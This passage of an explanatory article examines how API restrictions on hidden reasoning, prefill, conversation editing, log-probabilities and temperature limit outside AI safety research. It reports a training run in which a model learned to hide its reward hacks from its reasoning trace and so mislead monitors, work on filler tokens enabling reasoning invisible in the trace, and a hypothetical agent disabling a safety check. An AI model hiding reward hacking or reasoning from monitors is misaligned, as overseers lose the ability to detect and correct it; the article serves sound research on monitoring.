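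OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes help models solve problems without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase their control over what a trace contains. OpenAI expects that as models scale, they will become harder to monitor through their traces. According to press reports relayed by Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Astra would use recurrent depth, which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. If the trend continues, the traces that developers are hiding now could be more informative than those of later models.

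### Google's penalised reasoning

Developers can also make a trace less honest by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Google did not use the run for any production model. The figures for the run come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

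The share of the model's reward hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the traces were no longer visible, the rate at which they mentioned hacks stayed about the same. Google took this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning had caused the omissions.

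A rough calculation shows how badly this could mislead a monitor. Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start, and that number grew by the same 26%, to 126. The hacks it mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46. A monitor that counted only the mentioned hacks would report a modest improvement, even though the total had risen.

Google could see the change because it had full traces from throughout the run, a way to recognise hacks from the solutions alone, and a second run for comparison. Outside researchers had none of these, and they could not test the model because Google never released it.

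Outside researchers who can read only summaries of a model's reasoning can still catch some reward hacks by inspecting the code the model writes. But if the summaries never mention hacking, researchers cannot tell whether the model learned to keep quiet about it or the summariser dropped the admissions. Full traces would rule out the summariser, but researchers still would not know what the developer had penalised during training, and they would have no earlier version of the model to compare.

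OpenAI predicted this kind of effect in 2024, when it argued against training models' reasoning traces, and Google now cites its own result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The size of the effect may differ in other companies' models. Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what goes into their traces, so they might learn more quickly to leave things out.

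### Checking a token count without the tokens

Customers cannot check the token count a provider reports for a hidden trace, and an error in it would distort researchers' results as well as their bills.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls the deliberate version of this problem token inflation. A provider might report more tokens than the model generated, or pad the reasoning with text that contributes nothing to the answer. Padding could happen even if the provider published the trace. An auditor would therefore have to check, without seeing the full trace, both that the tokens exist and that they contributed to the answer.

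Researchers have proposed two main methods since 2025. *CoIn* (2025) relies on a third-party auditor that both the provider and the customer trust. The provider commits to the hidden tokens with a kind of cryptographic fingerprint, so it can't change them later. The auditor checks the token count using these commitments and embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It then checks whether the hidden text is relevant to the answer, to catch random or repeated filler. The method works only if the provider cooperates.

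The other method, PALACE, comes from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). It predicts how many reasoning tokens a problem should have taken and compares that with the number billed. If similar maths questions usually take around 2,000 tokens, a charge for 10,000 looks suspicious. But the number of tokens a reasoning model uses varies a lot from one attempt to the next, so the method is better suited to catching gross overcharging than an extra 10%.

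*Token Inflation* (2026) then showed that a dishonest provider could defeat both CoIn and PALACE. The provider could inflate token counts by an average of 1,469% without detection by CoIn, by reusing or inventing plausible blocks of reasoning. At that rate, a response that used 1,000 reasoning tokens would be billed as about 15,700. The provider could defeat PALACE by rewriting the answer, inserting trigger words that raise the prediction, or corrupting the data it supplies for training the predictor.

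These attacks show what a provider could do, but they aren't evidence that any company does it. *Token Inflation* concludes that a stronger guarantee would have to tie each reported count to independently verifiable evidence of the computation.

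## Experiments blocked by fixed reasoning and locked conversations

Researchers can learn what a reasoning trace does for a model without reading it. They can switch reasoning off and see which answers change, vary the amount of reasoning, or alter something the model read earlier and rerun the rest of the conversation. Over the past year, Anthropic and OpenAI have removed from their strongest models many of the controls these experiments need.

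### Comparing a model with and without reasoning

Researchers measure how much a model depends on its reasoning by asking it the same questions with reasoning on and off. The gap in performance matters for monitoring because a model that can work out how to cheat without writing anything down may leave no sign of it in its reasoning trace. Bürger and colleagues needed this comparison for their diagnosis study, which kept only the cases that a model almost never got right without a reasoning trace.

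Anthropic's API returns an error if a customer tries to turn reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's equivalent setting is an effort level called "none". According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company dropped it with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI also rejects it for GPT-6.2 Astra. The previous generation, GPT-5.6, accepted the setting, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists cheaper models that still do.

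| Can customers switch reasoning off? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6.1 Sol; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| Only at high effort or below | Opus 5; Haiku 5.5; Sonnet 5.5 (when it has no tools) | |
| Yes | Sonnet 5; Opus 4.8 and earlier | GPT-5.6; GPT-6 Sol and Luna; GPT-6.1 Terra |

Most customers lose little when they can't turn reasoning off. Anthropic points out that a model without reasoning has to get everything right on the first try, and OpenAI tells customers who used "none" to use "low" instead. But a model set to "low" can still reason, so that setting doesn't work for experiments that require reasoning to be off.

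The published measurements come from earlier models. *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step questions, compared direct answers with answers that followed written steps. Claude Opus 4.5 got 62.0% of multiple-choice questions right when answering directly and 76.7% with written steps. The older Claude Opus 4 got 52.0% and 73.1%, so the newer model seems to depend less on writing out its steps. However, Opus 4.5's "direct" answers were about three times as long as Opus 4's and may have included some reasoning, in which case the true gap between Opus 4.5's accuracy with and without written steps is larger.

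A stricter test forces the model to answer immediately. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition maths problems this way. The score rose to 51% when Greenblatt put filler unrelated to the problem, such as "1 2 3", before the answer.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) extended this to 13 models, which multiplied four-digit numbers, worked through nested arithmetic and counted variables in code. Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, though the best kind of filler differed between models. It also let Opus 4.5 satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without getting worse at its main task. These tasks were artificial, and the researchers don't claim that a model could use filler to evade a monitor in practice. They also caution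 that inserting tokens changes more than the amount of computation, so the gain may have other causes.

Nobody with ordinary access can repeat these tests properly on Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes some important recent claims harder to check. One example is the UK AI Security Institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra could solve 40-minute maths problems without writing out any working.

A researcher who can't turn reasoning off can set the lowest effort, ask the model to answer directly, and keep only the replies whose usage record shows no reasoning tokens. But Claude tends to skip reasoning on questions it judges simple. Suppose it skips reasoning on 300 of 1,000 questions and gets 285 of those right. That 95% accuracy applies only to questions it judged simple, and the researcher still doesn't know how it would do on the other 700 without reasoning.

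Researchers could still run the test on Claude Fable 5 another way. Customers couldn't switch off its reasoning, but they could force it to start its reply with a tool call, a structured request to a program. A researcher could define a tool that accepted only the letters A to D and so get an answer with no reasoning before it. Anthropic removed this option in the next version. According to its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, both models reject forced tool calls, as do Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

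Even where researchers can still turn reasoning off, doing so can have side effects. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* warns that Claude Opus 5 with reasoning off sometimes writes a tool call into its answer as ordinary text, so the tool never runs. In a test that relies on tools, this fault could cause part of any drop in score.

### From thinking budgets to effort levels

With Claude 4.5 and earlier reasoning models, a researcher could set a thinking budget, a target number of reasoning tokens for each request. Running the same questions at budgets of, for example, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens gave a curve of accuracy against reasoning, which showed whether extra reasoning helped on a task and where the gains stopped.

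Anthropic describes reasoning budgets as targets, and Claude could stop well before reaching one. But the researcher chose the target, and Claude reasoned on every request. Budgets still work on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic has deprecated them there, and its API rejects them on Claude 4.7 and later.

Customers now choose an effort level from "low" to "max". According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude may skip reasoning at any level. Effort also affects the whole response, so if an agent does better at "high" than at "medium", the cause could be more reasoning or more work between reasoning steps.

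The API still reports how many reasoning tokens each reply used, so researchers can plot accuracy against reasoning length afterwards. Averaging over the same questions at each effort level gives a handful of usable points. Plotting individual replies is misleading, because models reason longer about harder questions. If a model uses 500 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, then uses 10,000 on hard ones and gets 60% right, reasoning will appear to make it worse.

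Comparing different models is harder still, because "high" effort isn't a standard amount of reasoning. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* set both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to high effort with a cap of 24,000 output tokens. Others can reproduce that setup, but it doesn't ensure that the two models reasoned the same amount.

A cap on total tokens can't replace a reasoning budget either. Claude is more likely to reach the cap before answering a hard question, so a tight cap would mostly remove hard questions from the results.

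Researchers can also change the effort without meaning to. Most Claude models default to high effort, but Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, so a test of Opus 5 against Opus 5.5 at default settings also compares two effort levels. Claude also tends to reason less per request as a conversation gets longer. On OpenAI's newer models, a customer can change the effort partway through a conversation, but the effort field in the reply keeps showing the original level.

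### The end of prefill

Anthropic's API doesn't let researchers write the start of the model's reply (prefill) on Claude 4.6 and all later models, whether or not reasoning is on. Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore the last Opus model that allowed prefill with reasoning off.

Baherwani and colleagues prefilled the model's reply with filler followed by "Answer:", so the model's next words had to be its answer. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't accept prefill, so they had to write the filler themselves, and the researchers note that selection effects may have influenced those results. A model may write the filler correctly on some questions and not on others, and the replies that follow the format may not be typical of the rest.

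Prefill also let researchers plant a wrong step in the model's own working. For the question about the list 25, 26, ..., 100, a researcher using Opus 4.5 could switch reasoning off, ask for written working, and start the reply with "100 − 25 = 75, so". Claude would then either choose A (75) or correct the mistake and choose B (76).

On a later model, the researcher can put the same wrong step in the question or in a made-up earlier reply. Claude then reads the step as something already said and, on Fable 5.2, can reason about it in a hidden trace before answering. An answer of B might mean that the step had no influence, or that Claude spotted the mistake in that trace. Anthropic suggests using instructions in place of prefill, but they don't guarantee that the chosen words will appear in the response, as prefill does.

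### Preserved thinking

Customers' programs could once change earlier messages in a conversation while sending back the same encrypted reasoning blocks. In August 2026, Anthropic began to prevent this under a rule it calls preserved thinking.

The API now checks that everything before a reasoning block is the same as when Claude produced the block, including the standing instructions, the list of tools and every earlier message. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. Customers can choose to have it drop the affected blocks instead, and Claude then continues without that reasoning. An edit affects only the blocks after it.

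Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking* sets out which accounts the rule covers. A second restriction, on using a block in another account, applies to a slightly different set of models.

| Claude model | Accounts subject to the editing check | Can another account use the reasoning block? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All | Only a linked account |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Created on or after 31 August 2026 | Only a linked account |
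| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Created on or after 31 August 2026 | Usually |

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether Mythos 5.1, which only approved customers can use, runs the editing check. The migration guide says it does not, but the newer guide to reasoning lists it among the models that do.

Anthropic says it is trying to prevent distillation. It says that people trying to copy Claude's reasoning commonly alter earlier messages, often on an industrial scale and through thousands of fake accounts. It began with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. The account restriction is also meant to protect privacy, since an encrypted block may contain private information that someone sharing a transcript can't see.

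Anthropic accepts that editing a conversation has legitimate uses. Its servers can summarise older messages when a conversation gets too long. Customers can add or remove tools partway through, or add new instructions at the end instead of rewriting the old ones. These options will keep most commercial agents working, but none lets a researcher change an earlier message and keep the reasoning that came after it.

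OpenAI introduced a similar rule with GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026. If a customer inserts or edits something before a reasoning block, the API removes the block and still processes the request. It lists the removal in a field of the reply, so a researcher who doesn't check that field may not notice. The API also removes the block if the customer changes the identifier that shows which end user sent a request, so a researcher who gives every rerun a new identifier would lose the reasoning.

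OpenAI's rule is looser about deletion. Deleting a whole message does not by itself remove the later reasoning, whereas on Claude, deleting a message makes the check fail, just as editing one does.

### Changing one sentence in a long conversation

Suppose an agent built on Claude Fable 5.2 spends 40 steps repairing a company's software. At step 3 it reads a message that includes the sentence "The security team reviews every change." At step 40 it could finish sooner by switching off a failing safety check, but it leaves the check on. To test whether the sentence affected that choice, a researcher changes it to "The security team no longer reviews changes."

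Ideally, the researcher would keep everything else from steps 4 to 39, including the hidden reasoning, and rerun only step 40. Fable 5.2 no longer allows this from any account. If the researcher lets the API drop the affected blocks, the rerun goes ahead, but the agent has lost its reasoning from 36 steps in addition to having a different sentence.

An extra control can separate these two changes. The researcher removes the same reasoning blocks from the original conversation and reruns step 40 there as well. With invented figures for how often the agent leaves the safety check on, the results might look like this:

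| | Later reasoning kept | Later reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 80% | 60% |
| Edited sentence | Not allowed | 50% |

Comparing 50% with 80% would suggest that the sentence made a difference of 30 points. The control shows that 20 of those points came from losing the reasoning and 10 from the sentence. But the 10 points measure the sentence's effect only on an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning. If the real agent had noted the security review at step 4 and kept returning to it, the sentence could have mattered much more, and the researcher cannot test the sentence's effect with that reasoning intact.

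Losing the reasoning could easily have a large effect. Anthropic warns that dropping reasoning blocks can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes. Keeping hidden reasoning also helped raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. No one seems to have published an edit-and-rerun experiment on the affected Claude models, so outsiders don't know how large the effect is for those models.

The ideal version had a weakness even before the rule. The agent wrote its reasoning at steps 4 to 39 after reading the original sentence, and may have repeated the sentence in that reasoning. If it did, then after the edit it would see the new sentence in one place and the old one in its own reasoning. The researcher couldn't check for this because the reasoning is encrypted.

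A second option is to edit the sentence and rerun everything after it, with new reasoning from the agent. The API allows this, and the reruns measure the sentence's total effect on what the agent does, but they take far more work. The researcher has to restore the software to its state at step 3 and run many rollouts, or complete attempts, with each version of the sentence. The rollouts soon diverge, and many will never reach the failing safety check. If one in 20 reaches it, collecting 100 comparable decisions takes about 2,000 rollouts for each version. Even then, the researcher can't tell whether the sentence mattered at the final decision or changed what the agent did much earlier.

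The researcher could also keep the earlier conversation unchanged and add a message just before step 40 saying that the reviews have stopped. This keeps all the reasoning, but it tests how the agent reacts to the news. A convenient announcement just before a tempting choice may also make the model suspect that it is being tested.

On Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1, an account created before 31 August 2026 can still run the ideal version, so an established laboratory may be able to do an experiment that a new student can't do on the same model. On GPT-6.2, a researcher who plans ahead can put the sentence in its own message and delete that message later. OpenAI's rules allow the reasoning after it to stay.

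### Replicating a result from a shared transcript

Researchers who find an agent misbehaving often want others to check the result. If the misbehaviour is rare, starting the task again may not reproduce it. Sharing the transcript up to the last step before the misbehaviour is more efficient, because another group can then rerun the agent from that point many times.

With Fable 5.2, a second group trying to replicate a finding can load the first group's transcript, but its account can't use the first group's reasoning blocks. According to the developer guide *Preserved thinking*, the API drops them without returning an error, and Claude continues from the visible messages alone. If the first group saw misbehaviour in 30% of reruns and the second sees it in 5%, the original finding may have been a fluke, or the missing reasoning may have caused the misbehaviour.

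The reply lists any dropped blocks, so the second group can tell that some are missing, but it can't restore them. The first group can also publish results for a version with all the reasoning removed, which any account can rerun. However, that version tests a different condition from the original, and a behaviour that depends on the hidden reasoning may disappear. Accounts within one parent organisation are linked automatically, so colleagues there can still reproduce the original condition. Independent groups, whose replications would be the most valuable, usually can't.

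Transcripts from Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 remain easier to share, because any account can usually use the reasoning blocks in them. But the API may drop a block if the account that produced it loses good standing, so suspending a researcher's account could also stop other groups from reproducing that researcher's earlier results. OpenAI's rule against moving reasoning between organisations similarly limits the use of shared GPT-6.2 transcripts.

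## Token probabilities and sampling settings that APIs no longer offer

Some useful tests of a model require log-probabilities or control over temperature, but not its reasoning trace or an editable conversation. Customers of the strongest models now generally can't get log-probabilities or set the temperature.

### Softmax, log-probability and perplexity

The softmax function turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability at temperature T is

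p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. With invented figures for the question about the list 25, 26, ..., 100, other temperatures change them like this:

| Option | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (76, correct) | 79.1% | 60% | 43.8% |
| A (75) | 19.8% | 30% | 31.0% |
| C (22) | 0.8% | 6% | 13.9% |
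| D (23) | 0.4% | 4% | 11.3% |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so servers just pick the token with the highest score.

Top-p instead cuts off the unlikely tokens. In Google's example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With top-p set to 0.5, the server chooses between A and B and never picks C.

Because a passage's log-probability is the sum of ln p over its tokens, long passages get lower totals than short ones. To compare them fairly, researchers use perplexity, which averages over the N tokens in the passage:

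perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ_t ln p_t)

Here p_t is the probability the model assigned to token t, given the tokens before it. If a passage has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the average log-probability is −1.386 and the perplexity is 4. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if answers it gives with 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. To check this, a researcher asks many multiple-choice questions, records the probability of the letter the model chooses for each, and groups the answers by that probability. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

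Suppose a model answers 200 questions with 90% confidence and gets 150 (75%) right. It answers another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero, so the calibration error, averaged over all 300 questions, is 10 points.

OpenAI reported the results of this test on GPT-4 in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of the MMLU benchmark, the error rose about tenfold, from 0.007 after the first stage of training to 0.074 after the further training that made GPT-4 an assistant. Outsiders can't run this test on GPT-6 Astra to see whether the same thing happened, because they can't get its token probabilities.

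Companies also used log-probabilities to estimate how confident a model was in its answers. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer wrote that their team had scored answers drawn from retrieved documents this way, but had to remove the feature when they moved from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

A researcher can still ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. This percentage is worth measuring, but it is also text the model generates, and it may not match how often the model would repeat its answer.

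Google now sells a separate model, Gemini Decision 1, for quick yes-or-no, category and scoring decisions. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Google's announcements, Google describes these decisions as calibrated. Even if Gemini Decision 1 is well calibrated, that doesn't show whether Gemini 4 is.

### Test questions in the training data

People post test questions online, and developers train models on text from the internet. A model trained on a test's questions may score higher on that test than its ability justifies.

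*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of a test's questions to check whether a model was trained on them. Many tests are published with their questions in an arbitrary order. A model that was not trained on the published test would not be expected to give that order a higher probability than any other.

The researcher feeds the model the questions in the published order and adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, then does the same with shuffled copies. If the published order scores higher than all 99 shuffled copies, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 100. Oren and colleagues tested this method by planting test sets in a small model's training data. They could detect sets of only 1,000 questions that had appeared just a few times. They also checked several popular public models and found little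 evidence of widespread contamination.

A second method, Min-K% Prob, works on single passages by averaging the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens, for example the bottom 20%. A memorised passage usually contains fewer words with very low probabilities than an unfamiliar one. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), Shi, Ajith and colleagues used the method on OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and found signs that the model had been trained on many copyrighted books.

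This second method is less reliable. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that these methods barely beat guessing when the seen and unseen passages came from the same kind of source. Some of the earlier success may have come from differences in date or subject between the two sets of passages. The order test avoids this problem because the shuffled copies contain the same questions.

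Both methods need log-probabilities for text the researcher supplies. OpenAI's early completion API could return these, but its chat-style API returned them only for tokens the model wrote. Outside researchers therefore became unable to run these tests on OpenAI's best models before reasoning models existed, and an API that returned log-probabilities only for replies wouldn't make the tests possible again.

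Without token probabilities, researchers usually check whether a test question was in a model's training data by giving the model the first half and asking for the rest. If the model reproduces an unusual question word for word, the question was almost certainly in the data. Failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence that the question was absent, because training on a question can improve a model's answer even if the model can't recite the question, and developers also train models not to reproduce long passages.

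### Estimating rare behaviour

Suppose a researcher turns a model's reasoning off, describes a failing safety check, and asks whether to disable the check. The model nearly always answers "No", but gives "Yes" a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the model were asked this question ten million times a day, it would answer "Yes" about 1,000 times a day.

The log-probability of "Yes" is ln(0.0001), or about −9.21. If the API returns that number, the researcher can read it from a single call.

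Otherwise, the researcher has to keep asking until a "Yes" appears. If p is its probability, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%,

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3/p when p is small.

| Probability of the behaviour | Log-probability | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −4.61 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −6.91 | 2,995 |
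| 1 in 10,000 | −9.21 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.82 | About 3 million |

Seeing a behaviour once also gives only a very rough idea of how common it is. To estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of about 10% of its value, the researcher needs around 100 occurrences, or a million samples. Comparisons are expensive as well, because the researcher pays for every sample. If one model outputs "Yes" 1 time in 10,000 and another 2 times in 10,000, the researcher needs about 235,000 samples from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

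Even APIs that return log-probabilities usually list at most the 20 most likely tokens, so a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 may not appear. To measure the probability of an answer, researchers also have to add up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes". The returned values may also be inexact. Users in *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1* say that OpenAI removes special tokens and rescales the rest, and that the top token can show a probability of 100% while 19 others have nonzero probabilities.

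Sampling can miss a behaviour completely if the server cuts off unlikely tokens. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another OpenAI forum thread, a user says that some GPT-5 models had top-p fixed at 0.98. If so, the server would never choose the rare "Yes", because "No" alone has a probability above 98%. Customers with the same settings would never see "Yes" either, but it could still appear in a product that uses the model with a higher top-p.

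*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, shows how small output probabilities can be used to predict problems before a model's release. The researchers estimated how likely each of a modest number of test prompts was to produce a harmful output. They then measured how quickly the highest of these probabilities rose as they added prompts, and extended the trend to much larger numbers of prompts. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Outsiders who have to estimate each small probability by repeated sampling will struggle to do the same.

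### Why one call is not enough for a reasoning model

These calculations assume that the answer comes straight after the question. With a reasoning model, the overall probability of an answer is an average over all the traces r that the model might write first:

P(answer) = Σ_r P(r) × P(answer given r)

Suppose that on the list question, 70% of a model's traces end in 76 and 30% end in 75. After a trace that ends in 76, the model gives B a probability of 99.9%. A researcher who reads the log-probability of B from that reply would conclude that the model is almost certain, even though it gives the wrong answer about 30% of the time.

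The error can be far larger for rare behaviour. Suppose that one trace in 10,000 leads the model to switch off the safety check, and that after any other trace the probability of "Yes" is one in a billion. A researcher who makes one call will almost certainly get an ordinary trace and read a log-probability of about −20.7. The true overall rate is about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times higher than that reading implies.

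Restoring log-probabilities for final answers would help much less with reasoning models than with older ones, because researchers would still have to sample many reasoning traces. To measure a reasoning model's calibration, for example, it makes more sense to ask each question 20 or 50 times and use the share of replies that agree as its confidence.

With log-probabilities for the reasoning trace, a researcher could find the exact word at which the model nearly continued differently and start new attempts from there, instead of sampling until a rare trace appears. The API would also have to return the trace and let the user write part of it, but O'Reilly notes that no major provider lets customers write reasoning tokens.

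### Noticing silent model changes

Researchers can also use log-probabilities as a cheap way to detect when a developer updates a model without changing its name. They send the same short prompt at regular intervals, request a single token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely options. These vary slightly between requests even when the model stays the same, so researchers compare averages. A shift in an average that exceeds the usual noise indicates that something has changed.

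*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that tracking log probabilities could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is one small update to a model's parameters. The method was also about 1,000 times cheaper than existing ones, so a small group could check many models every day.

Without log-probabilities, researchers can still detect changes to a model by comparing samples of its text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested this on Meta's Llama models, which many companies run on their own servers. Using around ten samples per prompt, it found that text from 11 of 31 services differed statistically from that of the model Meta had released. A closed model has no released copy to compare with, so researchers need samples saved before the change. Small changes also take many more samples to detect.

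Developers announce some changes. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, and it advised customers to rerun affected evaluations. Image results from before the fix reflected the bug as well as the models' abilities.

Google redirects old model names to different models. Since 1 December 2026, Gemini API requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon will start going to Gemini 4 Carbon on 15 December, two months after Argon's release. Google announced both changes, but a researcher who reruns an old script without reading the release notes could easily publish results under the wrong model name.

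### Which models still offer them

OpenAI does not let users request log-probabilities or set custom values of temperature and top-p on GPT-6 Astra. On its other recent models, these restrictions depend mostly on whether reasoning is on.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accepted all three settings with reasoning off, which was the default, and returned an error with reasoning on. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano always returned an error. O'Reilly's statement that OpenAI provides no log-probabilities for GPT-5 models is therefore too broad. For the GPT-6 generation, OpenAI again tells customers to remove these settings unless reasoning is off. The settings are therefore available with reasoning off on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not on GPT-6.1 Sol, which always reasons.

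The GPT-6.2 models probably have the same two restrictions as GPT-6 Astra, because customers can't turn off the models' reasoning. OpenAI's release note for GPT-6.2 doesn't mention either one.

Even documented support has been unreliable. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several models with reasoning off. All returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed with a general server error when asked for two or more alternatives per position. Researchers need these alternatives to see the answers a model nearly gave. GPT-5.4 later worked with 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

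Google supported log-probabilities intermittently before support ended. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a user of Google's developer forum described almost a year in which log-probabilities worked on one of Google's two APIs, then the other, then both, then neither. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that log-probability requests to the Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro previews had started to fail that day, and another said the same had just happened on Gemini 2.5.

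In the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user called J_Kvt asked whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug or a decision. Someone apparently on Google's staff replied that the API was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but since 1 December the Gemini API has sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite remains available, but since September Google has limited the 2.5 models to customers who had already used them (Google, 2026). Gemini 4 probably doesn't return log-probabilities either, although Google's migration guide doesn't cover log-probabilities.

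Google removed control over sampling in stages. In May 2026, it strongly recommended leaving temperature and top-p at their defaults for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In July it deprecated both settings, and its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) warned that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite would ignore custom values. Google now tells customers moving to Gemini 4 to delete both settings, along with any request for more than one answer at a time.

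Anthropic has never offered log-probabilities, according to O'Reilly. Its models used to accept custom temperatures. But a user who worked through its guide to Claude Opus 4.7 reported in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* that any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k (a limit on how many tokens the model chooses from) now causes an error. Claude Opus 5 also rejects the temperature parameter.

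| Model | Log-probabilities | Custom temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and nano | No | Error |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | With reasoning off | With reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | With reasoning off | With reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Probably not | Probably not |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | Ignored |
| Gemini 4 | Probably not | Google says to remove it |
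| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 | Never offered | Error |

An ignored setting is worse for research than an error, because the script still runs and the paper reports a temperature that the server never used. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says that temperature and top-p "will be ignored" on Claude Opus 4.7. If two groups sent the same request to that model, one directly and one through OpenRouter, only the first would find out that its temperature had no effect.

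### Why developers withdrew them

None of the three companies seems to have fully explained why it withholds log-probabilities. O'Reilly points to distillation, since each reply is more useful for training a copy if it includes the probabilities of the tokens the model didn't choose. Preventing model theft is another possible motive. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used OpenAI's API to recover the final layer of two older models for under $20.

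OpenAI's current rule is that the API returns log-probabilities for GPT-5.4 only when reasoning is off. Preventing theft of the model's final layer doesn't explain this rule very well, because the final layer is presumably the same in both modes and a thief could switch reasoning off. The rule would make more sense if OpenAI wanted to protect the reasoning, or thought the final answer's probabilities mean little once a model has reasoned.

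There is a partial explanation for the setting's absence from Google's newer API, Interactions. LossFunctionary asked about it in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. According to the reply, Google had simplified the API to return only the model's top output, as "the single best answer". That suits most applications, but under random sampling the returned text is one draw from many possible answers, and researchers often want to know about the others.

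Google fixes the temperature because Gemini 3's reasoning works best at the default settings, according to its *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*. This is plausible, since DeepSeek recommends a temperature of about 0.6 for its open-weight R1 model because other values can lead to endless repetition or incoherent text. That risk is a good reason to warn customers who change the setting, but DeepSeek's users can still change it and observe the effects.

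### What a fixed temperature does to replication

Many older studies set the temperature to 0 so that a second group could run the same questions and get nearly the same answers. APIs for the newest models no longer offer that setting, so each run is a random draw at a temperature the developer chose, and a score from a single run can be misleading.

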